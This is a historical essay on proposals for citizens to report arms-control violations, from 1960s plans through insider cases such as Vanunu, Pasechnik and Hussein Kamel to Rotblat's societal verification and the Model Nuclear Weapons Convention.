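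Bansak (2012) connects the arrival of reconnaissance satellites with the decline of interest in non-physical inspection later in the 1960s. The timing fits, but the connection is a historian's inference, not a reason any negotiator gave. Satellites were also a poor substitute for citizen reporting under the treaties the superpowers drafted in 1962. The United States had first recovered film from a satellite in August 1960, a month before Khrushchev made his promise, but satellite cameras could not have shown whether somebody had kept a bomb inside a building.

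Biological weapons are a useful test of this explanation because satellites cannot show which microbes a laboratory is growing. If governments had dropped citizen reporting only because satellites did the job better, they had good reason to bring it back for biological weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification mechanism. This was partly because the United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969 and did not think it needed them. Still, the negotiators preferred a treaty without verification to one that asked scientists to report on their own governments.

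Governments had favoured instruments well before the SALT agreements. Finkelstein describes Project Vela, a Pentagon programme to improve detection of nuclear tests, as the largest American research investment in arms control, with a budget of $60 million in one year. Seismographs and satellites have a political advantage over letters from citizens, because the government that owns them controls the evidence they collect. It can publish the evidence, raise it quietly with the other side or ignore it to save a treaty it values. It would have much less choice if an international office already had the same information.

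### Which reasons mattered most

For the years up to 1962, the strongest explanation is that governments wanted to control what outsiders learned about them. The Soviet side said so openly, and its conduct in Vienna and in the test-ban talks was consistent with this. The evidence for the American side is thinner. It consists mainly of the judgments of scholars at the time and the fact that nobody tested Khrushchev's promise. The Soviet statements were about inspection in general, so applying them to citizen reporting is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because letters from citizens would reveal more than escorted inspectors could.

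The turn to countable launchers ranks second and explains more about the 1970s. It reduced the need for citizen reporting just as the superpowers began to sign major treaties. Satellites rank third because they made limits on launchers easy to check but can't explain the drafts of 1962 or the treaty on biological weapons. Secrecy and treason laws rank fourth because they mostly put the wish for control into law. Fear of false reports ranks last because governments did not give it as a reason for resisting inspection, although supporters of citizen reporting discussed it at length.

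Governments may also have overlooked citizen reporting more than they rejected it. Portnoy wrote in 1971 that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea since the first proposals. Jacobson and Stein observe that American planners tended to model arms control bodies on existing international organizations, without much thought about what the work required. Those organizations dealt with governments, so planners who copied them had little reason to consider reports from individual citizens.

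### Galtung's survey

Johan Galtung returned to the subject in 1967 with an article in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*. He thought lawyers had too much control over disarmament talks, and he saw inspection by the people as one of several ways to bypass them. According to Portnoy, he asked his scientific colleagues to design a free transistor radio for every household that could send and receive on the international authority's wavelength. Citizens could then have reported without using the post office, but the police can trace a radio transmitter, so they might soon have found a household that used one to report a secret factory.

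The article's evidence came from a 1964 survey in Norway, and Galtung later included the article in *Essays in Peace Research* with the subtitle "The Reaction of a Norwegian Population Sample". Portnoy cites its finding of overwhelming support, which agrees with Evan's results from six other countries. But such support was easy to find in Norway, which had a free press and no nuclear weapons. Few respondents can have imagined their own government building a secret arsenal.

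Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens would be less willing, and pointed to a strong tradition of ordinary people helping to enforce the law. Comrades' courts let neighbours and workmates judge minor offences, and volunteer guards patrolled the streets. These examples show that many Soviet citizens would report one another to the authorities. Reporting the authorities to foreigners is very different, and the habit of reporting one another could make it more dangerous, because the machinist's workmates might report her.

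### Portnoy's plan for multiple-warhead missiles

Portnoy also had a particular treaty in mind. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, and the Soviet Union was testing its own. Portnoy considered MIRVs potentially the most destabilizing nuclear weapon yet, because they multiplied warheads without adding missiles.

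If each side had 1,000 missiles in silos with one warhead each, an attacker would have to fire all of them to aim one warhead at every enemy silo, and would have none left. With three warheads on each missile, as on the new American Minuteman III, the attacker could aim 1,500 warheads at the 1,000 silos using 500 missiles and keep the other 500 in reserve. Missiles on submarines would still survive to strike back, so Portnoy thought such an attack far-fetched at the time. But he worried about peace depending on nobody finding a way to locate submarines.

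MIRVs were also hard to verify. A satellite can count missiles but can't see how many warheads are under the nose cone. An inspector would have to come within a few feet, and the host could change the warheads before the visit. Portnoy therefore proposed to ban both testing and deployment. Each side could watch for flight tests with its own instruments. Without more tests, the Soviet Union could not rely on its new missiles. American deployment would show up in congressional debates, budgets, contracts and newspapers. Citizen reports would add some assurance about what was happening inside the silos.

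The system would have been much simpler than anything Melman or Szilard designed. Newspapers in both countries would periodically print the agreement. A small SALT subcommittee would encourage people to report, and each government would mail test letters inside the other country. Staff on loan from the UN Secretary-General would open and sort the mail. Each government would then receive the reports about its rival, check them against its own intelligence and raise any serious ones at the talks. Portnoy did not propose rewards, asylum or a legal duty to report.

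MIRVs suited citizen reporting better than many other weapons, because a technician who fits three warheads to a missile can hardly mistake the job for something else. But few technicians did this work, and they were under military discipline. To ease Soviet fears of foreign propaganda, Portnoy also suggested letting each government veto messages to its people, arguing that the system only needed information to travel from citizens to the authority. But a government could then veto the advertisement that taught people to recognize what it was building.

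He also admitted that the Soviet Union might refuse a ban that left the Americans ahead in the technology. The agreements of 1972 did not restrict MIRVs, and the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, set limits on them and used a counting rule to deal with the hidden warheads. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as carrying them, whatever was inside. Each side could apply the rule by watching the other's flight tests, so it did not need information from technicians.

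## What insiders did in real secret weapons programmes, 1919 to 2003

The best test of Melman's claim that a single defector would expose a secret arms programme is how people behaved inside real ones. Somebody did talk in five well-known cases, from Germany in the 1920s to Iraq in the 1990s, but seldom early, and several of those who talked suffered badly for it.

### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

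The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany an air force. According to TribLive's *What Arms Inspections Wrought*, 337 Allied inspectors supervised 7,000 factories and once found 600 gun barrels behind secret walls. German liaison officers warned people at the sites before inspectors came, and the army moved weapons from depot to depot. Emil Julius Gumbel, a German statistician who had documented the political murders of the 1920s, wrote a chapter on this evasion for Melman's book. One trick was to keep crates of weapons moving by rail freight so that they never sat in a warehouse.

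There is no reliable count of the people involved, but soldiers, part-time volunteers, factory workers and officials together must have numbered in the tens of thousands. Many of them approved of the work. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes public support to resentment of the one-sided treaty, reinforced by poverty after the war. Bergien's *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (2008) describes wide support for illegal mobilization plans at the national and local levels. According to Melman, Germans commonly regarded any help to the inspectors as betrayal.

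Maria Sandmayer, a maid, tried to report a weapons cache in September 1920. Radio 1190's *In Vehmic Courts, 100 Years of Fascist Violence* recounts that she had seen more than 80 rifles in a closet on her former employer's estate, and cannons in a granary, and hoped for a reward. She had no safe channel for a report. When she asked at a printing press where to report illegal weapons, someone there sent her to a leader of the civil defence force, the militia that was hiding such weapons. Within two weeks she had been strangled to death in a Munich park.

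Right-wing paramilitaries killed other suspected informers, often from their own ranks, in what Germans called the Feme murders. Estimates range from 23 killings in Bavaria and the eastern regions between 1920 and 1923 to several hundred in all. Some victims were blackmailers or had quarrelled with comrades over money, so these estimates do not count only people who tried to report. In June 1921 an unknown gunman also shot Karl Gareis, a Bavarian member of parliament who had revealed secret arms depots there.

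Walter Bullerjahn went to prison as an informer, though nobody ever proved that he was one. He worked at a Berlin factory where the Allied commission had found hidden arms. In December 1925, after a closed trial, Germany's supreme court sentenced him to 15 years for treason. The Hawera Star's *High Treason* (1925) reported the accusation that he had sold the secret. According to the Auckland Star's *German Dreyfus* (1933), the secret witness against him was a director of the factory, who said British members of the commission had told him Bullerjahn was their source. At a new trial, the director's evidence conflicted with his earlier testimony, and the court acquitted Bullerjahn, who had already served six years.

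If the director's story was true, inspectors had revealed their informant to his employer, and if it was false, a rumour had put an innocent man in prison. Either would have discouraged other employees from reporting. Bullerjahn's case can't count as evidence that insiders report.

Journalists fared better than informers while the republic lasted. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, counts only eleven cases in which the supreme court convicted journalists of treason, most of them with communist ties. Sentences averaged 18 months of fortress confinement, a mild form of imprisonment, and amnesties often shortened them. The most famous case began in March 1929, when Carl von Ossietzky's magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser accusing the army of secretly developing an air force and working with the Soviet Red Army. The court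 sentenced both men to 18 months in 1931. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and was released under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him two months later. He won the Nobel Peace Prize after years in concentration camps and died in 1938, still under police guard.

The judges' reasoning shows why Clark and Sohn later wanted a law that bound individuals directly. In 1923 the court convicted Walter Oehme, who had reported on illegal recruitment. It held that the Versailles Treaty bound only states and that a citizen's duty was to "remain loyal to his own country". Whether Oehme's reports were true affected his sentence but not the verdict.

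In 1928 the court reproached two other journalists, Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob, for publishing violations without first reporting them to the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such reports, and the minister, Wilhelm Groener, confirmed that in the mid-1920s it had been unclear whom to tell. Jacob had written about a ferry accident that drowned 80 soldiers, claiming that many of the dead were illegal volunteers. The court found this false, and according to Tscheu, the prosecutors' files suggest he had relied mainly on hearsay. Better evidence would have had to come from people inside the units, who had more to fear than journalists.

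These disclosures had little effect on rearmament. The Allied governments already knew about most violations and tolerated some, so the German Foreign Office worried more about public opinion abroad. It often had prosecutions stopped because a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. After Ossietzky's conviction, the *New York Evening Post* argued that the court had effectively confirmed the article.

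A larger leak in December 1926 also changed little. The *Manchester Guardian* revealed the German army's dealings with the Red Army, partly through documents from the aircraft maker Junkers, which had fallen out with the German army over money. The German government lost a vote of confidence that month. But the Allied inspectors left on schedule in January 1927, and German pilots went on training in the Soviet Union until 1933. Melman's claim would predict such a leak, but the governments that could have enforced the treaty preferred not to.

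### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an organization disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, ran much of the work. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Many of them made vaccines or maintained equipment and knew little about the weapons.

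In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The émigré press reported an accident within months, and the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but outside scientists could not settle what had happened. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had defected in 1978, wrote in his memoirs that the military had never intended to give up biological weapons. He had not worked in the programme and could not tell anyone where to look.

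Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. He described a large network of laboratories and work on antibiotic-resistant plague. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years. Even at the lowest leak rate that Grimes estimated, 60,000 people would have produced about three leaks in that time, but no senior scientist from the programme is known to have come forward earlier.

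Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press Mikhail Gorbachev privately. In January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites, and Alibek helped to hide the work from them. He had long believed that the Americans were cheating too, but when he joined the return visit to the United States that December, he saw that they had abandoned their programme. He resigned soon afterwards, moved to the United States in 1992 and told American intelligence what he knew.

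Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. Pasechnik's defection and the collapse of the Soviet Union both contributed to this. Russia never let foreign inspectors into its main military biological sites, so they could not confirm that work there had ended. Both defectors lived freely in the West, and Pasechnik died in England in 2001.

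### Vanunu and the plant at Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from the mid-1970s until 1985. He took about 60 photographs inside the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs, which only about 150 of the centre's roughly 2,700 employees were allowed to enter. American scientists had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding this plant. Vanunu did not reveal a treaty violation, because Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

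In 1986 he took his story to *The Sunday Times* in London. Foreign intelligence services had believed for years that Israel had nuclear weapons, but had nothing this detailed. The newspaper brought in Frank Barnaby, a nuclear physicist, to question him, and spent several weeks checking his account. An Israeli agent used the delay to befriend Vanunu and persuade him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. The newspaper published the story on 5 October, five days after he disappeared, and estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 warheads.

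A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel forbade him to leave the country or speak to foreigners without permission. The Israeli government still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

Vanunu was already abroad and had a recipient who took him seriously, but neither protected him. A newspaper has to check an informant's story before printing it, and an inspectorate would also need time to check. Szilard's plan to take informants and their families into an international office would have been most useful during those weeks of checking.

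### Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that led the development of the nerve agents now known as Novichok. His job included checking whether traces of secret chemicals were escaping where foreign spies might detect them. He found dangerous levels outside the institute and came to believe that the military meant to keep the new agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

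He first wrote about this in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, two months after the failed coup against Gorbachev, but the article attracted little attention. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a longer account in *Moscow News*. By then the work had been going on for about 20 years. There is no reliable figure for how many people knew about it, but several institutes and test sites took part.

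The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. A court tried him behind closed doors in early 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests in Russia and abroad. He later moved to the United States. Ten years earlier he would probably have spent years in a labour camp, and few people outside the country would have heard of his trial.

Like Vanunu, Mirzayanov did not reveal a breach of a treaty then in force. His disclosure came unusually early, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. Governments could have used it to add the new agents to the convention's lists of chemicals that states must declare, but they did so only after the 2018 Novichok poisoning of a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The additions took effect in 2020, almost 28 years after the article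 in *Moscow News*.

### Iraq's scientists and Hussein Kamel

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, but in the 1980s it set up a secret programme that employed several thousand people. None of them told the inspectors who visited Iraq's declared reactors about it. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi engineer reached American forces and described uranium enrichment equipment that their bombing had missed. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

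The best-known Iraqi informant was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a feud with one of Saddam's sons. Five weeks earlier, United Nations inspectors had used import records to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents, but Iraq still denied putting them into weapons. The government did not know what Kamel would reveal, so it hurried to blame him for the concealment, led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents on a chicken farm, and admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents. Kamel's testimony may have mattered less than the government's fear of it.

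Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, which turned out to be essentially right. Few officials outside the inspectorate paid attention. In August 2002 the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, cited Kamel's defection as a reason to doubt inspections without mentioning that part of his testimony. Kamel had gone back to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen from his own clan had killed him within days.

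In late 2002 the Security Council tried something close to Bohn's interviews and Szilard's offer of a life abroad. Resolution 1441 let inspectors question any Iraqi in private and take scientists and their families out of the country. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that by 7 March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. No scientists left Iraq under the scheme before the American-led invasion later that month.

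American officials took this silence as a sign of intimidation, and fear was certainly part of it. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges, had buried plans and parts in his garden in 1991, and he told no inspector about them until after the invasion. But most of the scientists had no weapons to reveal, and to outsiders the frightened ones among them behaved much like frightened people who were hiding something.

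An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had asked for asylum in Germany in 1999, invented a story about mobile factories for biological weapons. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the story to the Security Council in February 2003, and Curveball later admitted that it was false. Portnoy had wanted a rival of the accused country to weed out weak reports before anyone acted on them. In this case the rival, the United States, was preparing for war and publicised a false report.

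### Early warning and defection

| Case | People involved | How long secrecy held | Who spoke, and to whom | What it changed | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Probably tens of thousands | Leaked from the early 1920s | Would-be informers to officials; journalists to the public | Very little | Murder for some informers; short prison terms for journalists, then Nazi persecution |
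| Soviet biological weapons | About 60,000 | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force | Pasechnik to Britain (1989); Alibek to the United States (1992) | Diplomatic pressure, visits and an official admission | Free lives in the West |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | About 2,700 at Dimona, 150 in the secret plant | About 20 years for the details | Vanunu to a British newspaper (1986) | Higher estimates of the arsenal | Abduction and 18 years in prison |
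| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | Unknown | About 20 years | Mirzayanov to Russian newspapers (1991–92) | Public knowledge; treaty lists only in 2020 | Arrest, a closed trial and dropped charges |
| Iraqi weapons | Several thousand in the nuclear programme | About 10 years | An engineer to American forces (1991); Kamel to UN inspectors (1995) | Discovery of equipment; release of documents | Kamel murdered after his return |

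A citizen reporting scheme is supposed to give warning while a violation is still small enough to stop. None of these programmes produced such a warning. The Iraqi engineer came closest, because Iraq had not yet built a nuclear bomb, but he spoke only after a war had brought inspectors into the country. The Soviet Union had been making biological weapons for many years when Pasechnik defected. Late disclosure can still end a programme or correct the official history, but it would not have protected a disarmed country from a surprise.

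Melman's scheme also relied on people who set out to report a violation and stayed in their own country, as Sandmayer and Mirzayanov did. But most of the information that led governments to act came from defectors, who took their knowledge with them when they left. Kamel was running from his family, and Alibek had spent years helping to deceive the West before he changed his mind. A reporting law would have made little difference to either man, and a postbox for reports would have made no difference.

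### Programmes missing from the record

These five cases cannot show how often secret programmes leak, because they are famous partly for having leaked. Suppose governments ran 20 secret programmes, of which insiders exposed 5, another 5 came out in some other way, such as a change of government, and 10 stayed secret. A historian would know about only 10 programmes and find that half had leaked, when the true share was a quarter.

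Programmes that became known without an informer are therefore especially useful. South Africa built six nuclear bombs with about a thousand people, and the full story became public in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had dismantled them. No insider is known to have told the public or the International Atomic Energy Agency before that. The Jewish underground in Palestine made weapons for about 20 years, in workshops that sometimes had more than a hundred workers. Its former leaders told Melman that they knew of no proven case of a British agent in their organization. They could talk freely because their side had won and had its own country.

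The record also leaves out some successful informants. Intelligence services rarely name a source who is still alive, and people who report safely have little reason to become known. If somebody other than Bullerjahn told the Allied commission about the arms in his factory, that person was never caught. The two omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Melman was right that a defector can expose a huge programme, but the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade without one.

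### The conditions that mattered most

There are too few cases to rank the factors with certainty, but what a disclosure achieved seems to have depended most on whether its recipient had the power and the will to act. Pasechnik and Kamel told governments or inspectors who could demand access and had reasons to do so. Vanunu had photographs, which are about as good as an insider's evidence can be, but no government with influence over Israel wanted to act on them. Sandmayer died because the first person she asked directed her to the wrong recipient.

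Whether people in a dictatorship spoke at all depended most on whether they could leave the country. Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all had permission to travel or the means to escape, which ordinary workers in their programmes lacked. Mirzayanov spoke at home, but only once the Soviet state was collapsing. Insiders also need to be able to stay abroad. Israel brought Vanunu back by force, and Kamel returned because he trusted a promise.

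Public approval of a programme made reporting more dangerous but did not prevent it. In Germany, because of that approval, people who reported faced killers, hostile judges and officials who looked away, yet pacifist journalists kept publishing. Approval probably does more to explain why many others said nothing, since they saw a foreign inspector as an enemy. The Soviet public did not know about its country's programme, so it could not approve or object, and secrecy and fear were enough to keep most people quiet.

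Whether insiders knew that a programme was illegal mattered least. Germans knew about the Versailles limits, and many were proud to evade them. Soviet scientists who knew about the 1972 convention could tell themselves, as Alibek did, that the Americans were breaking it too. Vanunu and Mirzayanov spoke out even though their governments had not broken any treaty in force. Publicizing the rules, as Melman and Bohn wanted, would help workers recognize a violation, but Alibek changed his mind only after he saw for himself that the Americans were following the rules.

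## Rotblat's revival of societal verification after the Cold War

Iraq's secret bomb programme helped revive the idea of citizen reporting by convincing Joseph Rotblat that the IAEA's inspection system was inadequate. Rotblat had left the wartime atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and later helped to found the Pugwash conferences. In a 1992 article for the journal Security Dialogue, he argued for citizen reporting under a new name, societal verification, and he made the case again in a book chapter the next year.

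The planners of around 1960 had wanted citizens to report violations of general and complete disarmament. Rotblat applied the idea to nuclear weapons alone, which he thought gave it a better chance. He called citizen reporting "an idea whose time has come" now that the Cold War had ended and the United Nations had regained its standing.

Rotblat attached two conditions: governments would have to trust one another enough to negotiate abolition, and an international authority would have to be strong enough to enforce it. Both seemed to be getting closer in 1992 but look distant now. Mayhew and colleagues note that by April 2026 the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement. The trust condition is also awkward, because governments that trust each other enough to abolish their weapons need informants least when they sign. A better reason to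 write citizen reporting into the treaty is that the law would remain if that trust faded.

### Why zero is different

Rotblat thought checks that were 90 to 95 per cent effective were too weak for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017), in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, put the American and Russian stockpiles at about 7,000 warheads each. If "95 per cent effective" means that inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the warheads a country has built, either government could hide about 350.

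Those 350 warheads stay hidden while the legal limit falls. The limits below 7,000 in this table come from a 2007 draft treaty, which would let each of the two countries keep 1,000 warheads after five years, 50 after ten and none after fifteen.

| Legal limit | Cheater's total | Honest rival's total | Cheater's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7,350 | 7,000 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.35 to 1 |
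| 50 | 400 | 50 | 8 to 1 |
| 0 | 350 | 0 | The rival has none |

The hidden warheads hardly matter at the top of the table, but they make their owner the only nuclear power at the bottom. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the original stockpile to get the number of hidden warheads below five.

Gaps of this size are realistic. The world has about 510 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to Mian and colleagues. An error of 1 per cent would be about 5 tonnes, enough for more than 600 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms each. South Africa had only six bombs and gave inspectors full access, yet the IAEA took until 2010, 19 years after the country's first declaration, to conclude that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. The delay was partly because South Africa had dismantled its bombs before inspectors arrived. Mian and colleagues therefore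 want inspectors to watch the dismantling. This would remove much of the doubt without help from citizens, but it would not reveal a warhead that a government had never declared.

Rotblat never calculated how much of the gap citizens could fill. Suppose instead that technical checks have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a secret arsenal, and that citizens have a separate chance of exposing it:

- if citizens would expose half of all secret arsenals, the chance of missing one is 5% × 0.5 = 2.5%
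- if they would expose 80 per cent, it is 5% × 0.2 = 1%
- if they would expose 98 per cent, it is 5% × 0.02 = 0.1%

So citizens would have to expose 49 out of 50 secret arsenals by themselves to bring the whole system to 99.9 per cent. Nothing in the record from Weimar Germany to Iraq suggests that they would. The chances of detection by inspectors and by citizens are probably not independent either. A dozen bombs in a vault are hard for a satellite to find and need few guards, so the arsenals that inspectors miss may be the ones that hardly anyone knows about.

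Rotblat's point that a concealed arsenal needs many specialists is fairly convincing for modern warheads, most of which contain tritium, a gas that decays and that somebody has to replace. It is less convincing for simple fission bombs, which could also be built quickly. Mian and colleagues quote a 1997 judgement by the US National Academy of Sciences that former nuclear powers could make a dozen simple weapons in as little as a few months. An informant would have to notice the work, decide to report it and convince the inspectorate within that time, whereas the first senior defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme took 14 years. Citizen reporting could still halve the risk, which would be worthwhile, but it could not provide the near certainty that Rotblat wanted.

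### Citizens and watchdogs

Rotblat considered citizen reporting the main channel, and wanted the treaty to include a specific clause requiring national laws that made it a right and a duty. Television and newspaper advertisements would remind people of the duty and explain how to reach the authority, which would have an office in each country. He was surprised that nobody had passed such laws before, and suggested putting the clause into every future treaty to see whether governments would accept it.

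The other channel was his watchdog organizations of scientists and engineers. Besides keeping their register of colleagues, they would look out for:

- new university projects without a proper justification
- a project that hired more young scientists and engineers than its stated purpose required
- large purchases of particular equipment or materials

Weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California would close or turn to civilian work. Rotblat expected this to make the register more useful, because once secrecy was no longer normal in science, a physicist who went quiet would attract attention.

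The method has worked at least once. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, inferred that scientists there were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But a whole field had stopped publishing at once, and a small project would be harder to spot. If a register lists 20,000 people and 5 per cent of them move or stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons, the watchdogs will see 1,000 changes. A secret project that recruits 100 more raises the total to 1,100, and a change in research funding could do the same. The watchdogs would have a better chance of detecting the project if they noticed 40 plutonium chemists moving to the same town.

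A government can also give its scientists a cover story. A register would have shown Biopreparat's microbiologists in plausible jobs at a pharmaceutical enterprise. Watchdogs are therefore better at showing inspectors where to ask questions than at proving a violation, and they need an insider to explain what the new hires are doing.

### Dictatorships, hoaxes and rewards

Rotblat reused Evan's 1958 poll as evidence that enough citizens would report, but the people polled all lived in democracies. To test his scheme on a dictatorship, he chose Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Once nearly every other country had signed, he argued, a refusal to join would lead other states to assume that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they would use sanctions and import controls to make building one impossible. If Iraq joined, it would have to accept the authority's offices on its territory, which would make it easier for its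 citizens to report.

Events have since partly tested both halves of this argument. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and exploded its first nuclear device in 2006, so isolation does not reliably stop a determined government. Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002, but most of the people the inspectors asked to interview privately did not accept their terms. Rotblat could fairly answer that neither country faced a world that had already given up nuclear weapons. He conceded that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in such places, but he still expected many scientists there to report out of conscience, which none in Iraq's nuclear programme had done before the Gulf War.

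Rotblat worried more about hoaxes. He saw that a government planning to cheat might deliberately start a flood of false alarms. Under his scheme, the authority would ignore anonymous reports, check each sender's good faith, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. He was reassured that communities were learning to live with hoax bomb threats against aircraft. But the comparison makes his scheme look more workable than it is, because police can establish within a few hours whether there is a bomb on an aircraft, while a search for one somewhere in Russia may never end. Punishment would also fall on the wrong people, since a government would hardly prosecute its own hoaxers, and an honest worker might fear that a mistake would look like a lie.

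The rule against anonymous reports is the weakest of these answers. It would exclude frightened people with good evidence without stopping skilled liars. German intelligence knew who Curveball was when he invented Iraq's mobile weapons factories. An unsigned letter with a photograph and a map reference is easier to check than a signed one containing only a rumour. The authority would do better to sort reports by whether it can check them.

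Rotblat was undecided about rewards. He feared that payment would attract false reports, but he allowed that money might sometimes help. His concern is reasonable if people are paid just for reporting, but much less so if the authority pays only after its inspectors have found the bomb.

### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts soon put the idea into treaty language in a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997, and submitted a revised version with Malaysia in 2007. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) contains the full revised text, with square brackets around alternatives and wording that the drafters had not all agreed on. The two governments called it a work in progress and did not expect a real treaty to copy it exactly.

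Under the model convention, "Persons shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency", and this duty overrides secrecy laws and employment contracts. "Persons" includes companies, so a firm that received a suspicious order would have to report it too. The model convention does not list failure to report as a crime.

The protections are more detailed than anything in the plans of 1956 to 1961:

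- **Prosecution.** No state may arrest or try a person for giving information to the Agency or to the national office that deals with it. The words "in good faith" are in brackets.
- **Work.** Employers may not discriminate against people who report a suspected violation or oppose a practice because they suspect it is one. Clark and Sohn's ban on penalties had bound only nations.
- **Appeal.** Anyone who suffers an official decision at home because of a report may appeal to the Agency, whose ruling is final.
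- **Asylum.** Every other member state must offer asylum if the person is in danger.
- **Confession.** People who admit their own part in a violation before the Agency hears of it elsewhere may escape punishment.

A bracketed clause would keep a report confidential until formal charges, except where the investigation requires disclosure. This solves the problem of anonymity better than Rotblat's answer, because the Agency would know the informant's name without revealing it to the accused government. Another bracketed clause would let the Agency's Executive Council pay for important information. But every recognized nuclear-weapon state that joined would have a seat on that council, so an accused government might help decide whether to pay the informant.

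The brackets around "good faith" reflect a disagreement about hoaxes. Including the words would let a prosecutor take an informant to court by claiming that the informant had lied, but omitting them would give even a malicious liar immunity. The immunity also covers only reports to official bodies, so it would not have protected Vanunu, who went to a newspaper.

*Security and Survival* (1999), a commentary on the model's first version by the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), calls protecting informants vital. It adds that the model is meant to keep knowledge about nuclear weapons public, partly so that citizens can recognize forbidden work. That would help meet Portnoy's condition that people must be able to recognize a violation, but some of this knowledge would also help people who wanted to build a bomb.

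The Agency's staff would still take any doubts raised by a report to the accused government first, and would tell the Executive Council only if they could not settle them with that government. The Agency would also have no police, so an informant in custody would depend on pressure from other governments. The model gives informants nearly all the rights that Clark and Sohn wanted for them, but not the UN force that was meant to uphold those rights.

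### What governments have signed

Rotblat's suggestion came too late for the Chemical Weapons Convention, because negotiators had finished the text in September 1992. The convention requires each member to punish people who make chemical weapons, but it neither obliges anyone to report them nor protects informants. Inspectors may interview a plant's staff only with representatives of the inspected government present. Only a member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspect site, so a chemist with evidence would have to persuade a foreign government to demand one.

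Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, when Rotblat's proposal was still recent, but did not include it. The treaty, which has still not entered into force, is even less open to informants. An inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information from a state's own instruments, or both. An engineer's account of a secret test could lead a government to examine its seismic data more closely, but it could not justify an inspection.

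In 2015, a UN working group listed citizen reporting among measures that might help to verify nuclear disarmament. The idea came closest to inclusion in a treaty in 2017, when a proposal during the talks on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons called for a "Rotblat clause" on citizens' reports and their protection. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the negotiators did not agree to it. Most of them came from countries without nuclear weapons, so a wish to protect their own nuclear secrets can hardly explain the refusal.

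Article 5 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) requires members to take legal and other measures, including criminal penalties, against forbidden activities. It does not mention informants, but it leaves each country free to protect them. In an essay in the same UNIDIR volume as Ritchie's *Constructing verification* (2022), Sébastien Philippe and Zia Mian propose that any nuclear power that disarms under the treaty put a Rotblat clause into its own law, with a public right to know, a duty to report anything of concern and protection for whistleblowers. They trace the idea to a 1946 essay in which Szilard expected scientists and engineers to be the main guardians of an agreement. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the proposal has not been tried.

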